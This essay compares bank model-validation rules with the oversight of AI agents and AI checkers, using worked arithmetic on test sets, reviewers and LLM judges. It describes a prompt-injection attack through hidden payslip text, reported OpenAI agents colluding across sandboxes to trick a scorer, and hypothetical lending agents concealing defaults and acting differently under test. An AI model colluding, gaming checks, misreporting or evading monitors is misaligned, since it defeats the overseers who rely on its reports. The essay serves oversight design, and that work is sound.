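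The OCC also wants a bank to be able to define the permitted use in testable terms. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose a bank allows an agent only to answer questions, but the agent waives a $35 fee for a customer who deserved the waiver. Outcomes analysis would find nothing wrong, but the agent has done something the bank thought it couldn't do, and the next waiver may go to someone who doesn't deserve it.

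### India adds safeguards to its model guidance

The model guidance that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued in December 2026 covers generative and agentic AI. It also allows alternative tests for outside models that a bank can't inspect the inner workings of. Kumari reports that AI that generates content, or that can use tools and data or act independently, faces extra requirements for human oversight, verification of outputs, and measures to deal with limited explainability and varying outputs.

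The RBI's June draft envisaged a "kill switch" for overriding or shutting down an active model, but Mint reports that the final version prescribes no uniform standard for kill switches or human oversight. Indian banks should still verify an agent's outputs, but they have to decide for themselves who does it and how often.

The Indian and American approaches may differ less in practice than in form, because both rely on proportionate controls, human oversight and the bank's accountability for outside systems. The main difference is that an Indian bank's model validation policy must also cover its language models, while an American bank could put them under a different department with no tradition of effective challenge.

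### Test sets, reviewers and AI graders

Greenberg Traurig lists several kinds of testing in the OCC's framework, including adversarial testing and the use of one language model to grade another. These are options for examiners to consider, so the list doesn't show how many banks use these methods or how many faults the methods find. Banks also have good reasons not to publish their results, since fraudsters and customers' lawyers could use a stated error rate. But the arithmetic of each method shows what a bank could learn from it.

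A test set is a collection of questions with known answers. If the assistant answers 300 representative questions without a mistake, the validator can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would answer all 300 correctly only 4.9 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions, again without a mistake. Even then, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month could be giving nearly 100 wrong answers.

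These figures apply only to questions like those in the test, so they don't show how well the system resists someone trying to make it fail. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the system reads. A loan applicant might upload a payslip with instructions, in white text on a white background, to record twice the income. Ordinary payslips contain no such text, so testing the system on a random sample of past applications won't reveal the weakness. Banks also need testers, often called a red team, who deliberately attack the system.

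Human review can catch errors before they do harm, if the reviewer has time to think. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches a system and can intervene. According to National Law Review, the agency warns that approval may not be meaningful if it amounts to little more than clicking a button. If an agent proposes 1,200 refunds a day and one employee approves them in an eight-hour shift, the employee has an average of 24 seconds for each.

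A bank can test whether human review is enough by planting errors, since a list of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer is careful. Suppose the bank adds 40 wrong refunds to the queue over a month and the reviewer stops 26 of them, or 65 percent. If 2 percent of the agent's 1,200 daily proposals are wrong, that is 24 errors a day, and at that rate about eight get past the reviewer. The bank can then decide whether to hire another reviewer or restrict the agent to small refunds.

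For agents, monitoring also has to limit the damage. In some failures, the agent keeps running normally while doing the wrong thing. Suppose an agent releases 2,000 payment holds a day, worth an average of $1,500 each, and a bad update makes 30 percent of the releases wrong. The bank could lose $900,000 in one day. If the agent has to stop after every 100 releases until someone has checked a sample, the expected loss before the first check is $45,000. Doing 20 checks a day is inconvenient, but it also limits the harm from faults that nobody thought to test for.

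According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that after a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each customer, and have someone independently verify that the repair is complete. The independent check is useful because the team that ran the agent would prefer to find few harmed customers.

Grading by a second language model, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", is attractive because the judge can read every answer, which no human team could do. But its grades need correcting. If 5 percent of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, it will flag 875 answers when only 500 are wrong.

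| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right answers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 8.75 percent of the answers, although only 5 percent are wrong, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. If the bank knows how often the judge is right, it can recover the true rate:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

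In this example, the estimated share of wrong answers is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5 percent. People have to grade some answers themselves to learn the catch rate. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 wrong answers, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from 65 percent, so planted errors are useful for this too.

An update can change the judge's catch rate, and will probably lower it if the judge and the assistant run on the same language model. Suppose the new version makes a mistake about fees that it also misses when it acts as the judge, and the catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. The judge now flags only 6.75 percent of the answers. A bank that still assumes a catch rate of 80 percent will calculate an error rate of 2.3 percent and conclude that the assistant has improved, although 5 percent of its answers are still wrong. A judge from a different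 supplier is safer, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

### Room for better rules, or a gap

The best argument for the exclusion is that rules written for probability-of-default models fit language models badly. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the 2011 guidance is widely viewed as overly prescriptive and unclear in key areas, and bankers complained that examiners had applied it to AI anyway. Extending the guidance might have led to long documents about the theory behind language models, which is a theory nobody can usefully review. Waiting also allowed the OCC to write a framework centered on autonomy and consequences, which it plans to update regularly. The OCC drafted the framework with the help of AI and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

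Critics reply that banks were using the technology in the meantime. The commentary in American Banker objects that the agencies left bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The increase suggests that mistakes involving the technology are costing money, but it is less alarming than it looks because the figure is not limited to banks and few companies were using generative AI in 2021.

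The gap also lasted longer for some banks than for others. The OCC published its framework more than six months after the exclusion, and Mayer Brown notes that the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish one for AI. OCC examiners do not supervise state-chartered banks, but Steptoe reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had issued its own framework for state examiners in September.

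The agencies' reason for the exclusion would have been stronger in 2011 than it was in 2026. SR 11-7 had detailed provisions that were hard to apply to a language model, but SR 26-2 removed most of them. It mostly keeps general principles, such as effective challenge and outcomes analysis, which apply fairly easily to an assistant or an agent. The OCC itself now tells examiners that some of these principles may be instructive.

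When an American bank moves its lending decisions from a logistic regression to a language model, the guidance that describes effective challenge no longer covers those decisions. The agencies could have kept the principles for every system that makes or influences an important decision, as the RBI did, and left only the technical methods for later. The OCC's framework puts real-time credit decisions in its most critical tier, but tells examiners only that such uses "may warrant" more independent validation.

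## What the banking record suggests for organizations run by AI

Suppose AI agents run a small lender. They read loan applications, set interest rates, collect payments and answer complaints. Each month they also write the risk report on which the lender's three human directors rely. A second AI, from the same supplier, checks that report. It has no part in lending, works from its own instructions and sends its findings straight to the directors, so on paper it is as independent as the 2011 guidance asked a bank's validators to be. (The lender and its figures are invented.)

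One spring the agents start lending to seasonal workers, and they assume these borrowers earn as much all year as they do in the busy months. The risk report gives the new loans an average probability of default (PD) of 2 percent, when the true figure is 3 percent. The checker reads the same payslips, makes the same assumption and confirms the 2 percent, so the directors see two documents that agree.

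The separate reporting line gave the checker no reason to please the lending agents, but it could not remove a mistake both systems had learned. Eckhardt and Lee's warning about faults that are hard for everyone applies strongly here, because two systems built on one model will probably struggle with nearly all the same faults.

### Incentives, competence and influence in an AI checker

The people who choose the checker can choose a lenient one, even if the checker itself seems immune to the collusion that economists worry about because it has no bonus to lose and needs no favors. If the lender tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the set that raises the fewest objections, the effect resembles that of a bribe. The supplier also has a reason not to sell a checker that keeps finding fault with the supplier's own agents. And since suppliers train models partly on ratings of their answers,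 a checker could learn to write reassuring reports if readers rated those more highly.

AI systems may also cooperate in ways that nobody arranged. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that he and two other outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) had used an unsanctioned message board. Agents coordinated for days to trick the program that scored the test. Separate reporting lines would not have kept these agents apart, since even separate sandboxes failed to do so.

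The checker is likely to have the same weaknesses as the agents, because it learned most of what it knows about lending from the same training. Its competence is easy to overrate because it can read every loan file and probably knows as much about lending as they do.

In one respect, an AI checker can have more influence than any bank validator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs every action its internal agents propose through an automated monitor before the action takes effect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A validator who objects to a model writes a report and waits, whereas this monitor can stop the action itself. (The number of blocks does not show how many actions deserved one.)

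A monitor that checks one action at a time would not help with the seasonal workers, because each loan looks reasonable by itself. The directors have to decide to stop making such loans, but the lending agents can soften the checker's findings if they summarize them for the directors. The lender could send the directors the findings unedited and automatically suspend the affected type of loan until a director lifts the suspension. JPMorgan's reviewers had no similar safeguard in 2012, when they approved a model on the promise that it would be fixed.

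### A human checker who cannot keep up

A human checker would not share the agents' training, but may be unable to keep up with their work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. One monitoring system, which examines actions afterwards, flags about 100,000 records a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people, Mint reports. If 100 of the records flagged in a week showed something serious, people would see at most half of them, even if the automated review ranked every record perfectly. People would also miss any kind of problem the automated review fails to recognize, because they see only the records it passes on.

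Volume is a problem even for work that people understand well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A reviewer in that position can slow the work down or read less carefully, and managers will usually prefer less careful reading to a delay.

But the lender's directors can check the agents' results without following the reasoning behind them. One person could pick 50 seasonal borrowers at random and ask their employers how much each borrower had earned over the whole year. That would take a few days, require no understanding of AI, and almost certainly expose the mistake.

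### How AI judges treat mistakes like their own

Experiments suggest that the lender's problem is realistic. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge answers from 39 models. Each of the 39 answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The judges then decided, without an answer key, whether each written answer was right. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's.

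The researchers measured similarity with a statistic that, like Cohen's kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models resemble accurate judges, which explains part of the correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

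One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

A judge can produce such a result without favoring related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also marks right answers as wrong on questions it would get wrong itself. In their data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. If the lender upgrades its agents but keeps the old checker, it should therefore expect more objections to good decisions.

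Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations on multiple-choice questions. Reviewing a loan file is a different task. But Britain's AI Security Institute also notes evidence that automated graders favor models from their own family, and it concludes that evaluators need to test a grader on the specific task before relying on it.

### Whether a different supplier helps

A checker bought from another vendor may still repeat the errors of the model it checks. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

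After the researchers allowed for accuracy and some other characteristics, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement in the first set and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency among 130 models when they compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

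Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A lender that bought its agents from one company and its checker from the other would get almost no independent check on the agents' errors.

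Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models. Each model chose the better response in 400 pairs for which the researchers had a reference answer. The correlation between two leading models' errors averaged 0.42 when the models came from different suppliers and 0.40 when both were Gemini models, so changing the supplier did not reduce the overlap. The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model, which anyone can download.

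These correlations can be turned into something more useful to the lender. If two models are each wrong on a share e of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the second repeats this share of the first one's errors:

share repeated = e + ρ × (1 − e)

The leading models were wrong on about 11 percent of pairs, so a checker from another supplier would repeat about 48 percent of the errors (0.11 + 0.42 × 0.89). The table applies the same calculation to the other cases. Its last two columns are approximate because they are based on the average accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues report.

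| Who checks a leading model | Correlation of errors | Errors the checker repeats | Right answers it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of equal accuracy with independent errors | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| A leading model from another supplier | 0.42 | 48% | 6% |
| A second Gemini model checking a Gemini model | 0.40 | 48% | 8% |
| A small open-weight model | 0.07 | 43% | 33% |

The small model would repeat nearly as many of the errors as a leading model would, despite its low correlation, because it is wrong about a third of the time. It would also dispute a third of the right answers. On these pairs, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 percent of the time, and a vote of all six leading judges and five small ones was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a second set, about safety, the leading judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel beat the trio by 71.3 percent to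 68.0. Adding weaker models seems worthwhile mainly where the strong ones are unreliable.

Part of the measured overlap in the judges' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. Suppose three judges each get 5 percent of pairs wrong, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 3 percent. Their measured accuracy would be about 92 percent, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. GPT, Claude and Grok had an average accuracy of 92 percent and a correlation of 0.56, so a few bad labels could account for much of that correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key barely changed their results, but they tested this on the small models, which make far more errors of their own.

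Two other papers from 2026 suggest the same. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, on language tests where 100 people had labeled each item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is closer to lending because it concerns forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That comparison exaggerates the difference if the human figures come from other kinds of question, since even excellent forecasters all err together when something unlikely happens.

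*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors. The improvement depended on how differently the two stages erred. Replacing a judge with the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's improved the results by 10 points, while using the one whose errors overlapped most improved them by 3. This rests on six arrangements and two judges, so it is only suggestive. It does mean that a buyer has to measure the overlap and cannot infer it from the brand.

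Even a different kind of software may not provide an independent check if it is given the same material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of automated judge and found that they tended to be wrong on the same items. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written instructions, so any judge that followed the instructions would disagree with the graders in the same way.

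The lender would therefore probably gain more by giving the checker different evidence than by switching to a checker from another supplier. With twelve months of bank statements, the checker could detect that the wages stop in October, which no supplier's checker could learn from the summer payslips alone.

### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. The nonprofit Epoch AI developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none of it had reached AL5.

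Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to determine who had led the work, and it noted that its own models had rated the work. Claude, which did much of the work and may have written some of the records, therefore also helped decide who had led it.

It isn't clear which way this would distort the figure. A model might give AI too much credit, or might miss a decision that people made in a meeting and never wrote down. Anthropic's interests are also mixed, because a high figure advertises Claude to customers and investors but strengthens the argument for regulating the company.

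The very low February figure is some reassurance, because a rater that tended to label any work as AI-led would have produced a higher one. But by August, people and AI were sharing far more of the work, and a rater is more likely to mistake collaboration for AI leadership than to label work done without AI as AI-led. Claude collaborated on or led about 90 percent of the work. If the rater counted one in ten of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the true share led by Claude was about 19 percent instead of 26.

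Outsiders could estimate the share to within about 4 points by rating a random sample of only 400 tasks themselves. They would need access to the people who did the work as well as the records. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index with third-party validation.

### Outsiders inside the AI developers

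Several outside checks on AI developers began or expanded in 2026. For each one, the experience of banks suggests asking what the checkers can see, who pays them, whether they understand the work, and whether they can stop it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating its agents. It states that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the investigators were unpaid, which removes one motive for leniency, though they may still want to be invited back.

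The three were competent to read the agents' exchanges, but according to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An investigator who had only those files would be like a bank validator whose data came from the traders. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

The investigators could publish but not stop anything. Ghaffary mentioned in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had itself paused some training after the attack. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

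METR had far longer at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This supports the general direction of Anthropic's index but does not confirm the 26 percent, because METR measured something else. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had sensitive internal data and complete independence in its conclusions.

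The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed much of the evidence METR found most revealing. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. McCandlish defended the removals as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster. Vendors of credit models also use the first argument. The second is specific to AI and is stronger, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger it describes.

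Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and, Ghaffary reports, to give them access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Permanent access should reveal more than a six-day visit, but evaluators who share an office with developers may report less of what they find, as can happen with validators in banks. The risk is greater if Anthropic pays the evaluators or can end their placement, because an evaluator who objects could then lose income or access.

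On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, it can pick a lenient one, much as a vendor can when it commissions a review of its own model. An auditor who is good at checking controls may be unable to tell whether an AI behaved well only because it recognized a test. Without a law behind the accord, an auditor's objection can stop a model only if the company agrees.

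Reviewers without legal power can still prompt changes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes that it expected Anthropic to make. This is close to what American bank supervisors meant by effective challenge, and they too looked for documents or models that had changed because someone objected. But correcting a report costs a company much less than withdrawing a product.

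### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but an AI-run lender might not if the agents that made the loans also keep the accounts. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans to seasonal workers. The agents estimate a probability of default (PD) of 2 percent, or 20 defaults, but the true PD is 3 percent, or 30 defaults. When 12 of the 30 borrowers who would default fall behind, the agents add each borrower's missed payments to a new loan. The books then show only 18 defaults, so the PD model passes its back-test. The agents may not intend to deceive anyone, since offering new terms to a struggling customer can be good service.

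Human lenders hide bad loans in the same way, and JPMorgan's traders chose the prices used to calculate their own losses. But a bank run by people has many employees who might notice, and some of them will tell someone. At the AI-run lender, the best protection is a record the agents can't write to. For instance, the directors could compare the payments recorded in the loan accounts with the cash that arrives at another bank.

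An AI may also behave differently when someone is testing it. OpenAI's agents worked hard to understand and deceive a scoring program. Suppose the lending agents make a serious mistake on 1 percent of test applications but on 3 percent of real ones. The directors could have someone examine 500 real loans chosen at random and raise an alarm if ten or more contain serious mistakes. This check would detect the higher error rate about 93 percent of the time. If the real rate were also 1 percent, it would give a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. The check works only if the examiner can recognize a mistake without the agents' help.

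The law can fine a bank and remove its managers, but it can't do anything comparable to an agent. The penalty therefore falls on directors who may not understand what the agents did, though it still gives them a reason to pay for good checks. The lender in the example would also have a supervisor because it lends money, whereas AI developers in the United States have no equivalent. ETV Bharat notes that the companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Supervision did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but its examiners had powers they could have used sooner.

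In other ways AI is much easier to check than a bank's staff. Nobody can rerun JPMorgan's 2012 model review with the trading desk's emails removed to see whether the reviewers would have refused approval. But an investigator with the right access can run the same AI checker on the same file a thousand times, with and without a message urging it to approve. The investigator can also change only a borrower's occupation, or add a second checker and count the extra faults it finds.

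The experiment with planted faults and about 170 reviews in each group would be expensive for a bank, but an AI system might complete it in an afternoon. Human reviewers would also soon learn to expect planted faults, but a fresh copy of an AI checker has no memory of earlier tests. Before buying a checker, the directors could measure how many of the agents' mistakes it repeats.

However, rerunning the agents does not produce new data on defaults. A million simulated applications will show how consistently the agents treat seasonal workers, but not how many of these borrowers will repay. Finding that out requires waiting for the results of real loans or asking someone who knows the trade.

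### Whether to carry bank practice over

People who favor something like bank validation can point out that AI researchers keep arriving at similar methods. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a trusted sample to measure both accuracy and shared errors, which are both forms of outcomes analysis. METR demands access to models, staff and records similar to the access bank inspectors already have. The Reserve Bank of India has put generative and agentic AI under the same guidance as other models, and the OCC tells its examiners that serious uses may need more independent validation.

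This side of the argument is strongest for organizations like the lender. It makes many similar loans, each mistake is small, and someone outside can eventually count the results. Banks have also long tested vendor models whose inner workings they could not inspect, which is an answer to the objection that nobody can explain how a language model works.

Opponents can answer that the practice is too slow and forgiving. A bank validates a model, waits a year for defaults and corrects the estimate, and deposit insurance pays if the bank fails in the meantime. An AI supplier may replace a model several times in that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, fears that AI could take over its own development within about a year and that this could kill everyone. If he is right, a method that relies on learning from repeated losses is of little use, because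 nobody would be left to learn from that one. His forecast extends a trend that METR estimates only roughly, at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

He was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people, since insiders at the companies had already been giving similar warnings. The bank cases also show that a warning can have little effect. JPMorgan's reviewers and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners both wrote down problems that nobody fixed in time.

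People disagree partly because they have different organizations in mind. Careful sampling and independent records would probably protect the AI-run lender fairly well, and would cost less than they do at a bank. They would do less for a company whose AI is building the next AI, because it has no large set of past cases with known outcomes to sample. A checker there has to argue from indirect evidence, and the company can dispute the argument.

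That may already be happening. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote the policy and will also apply it, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.
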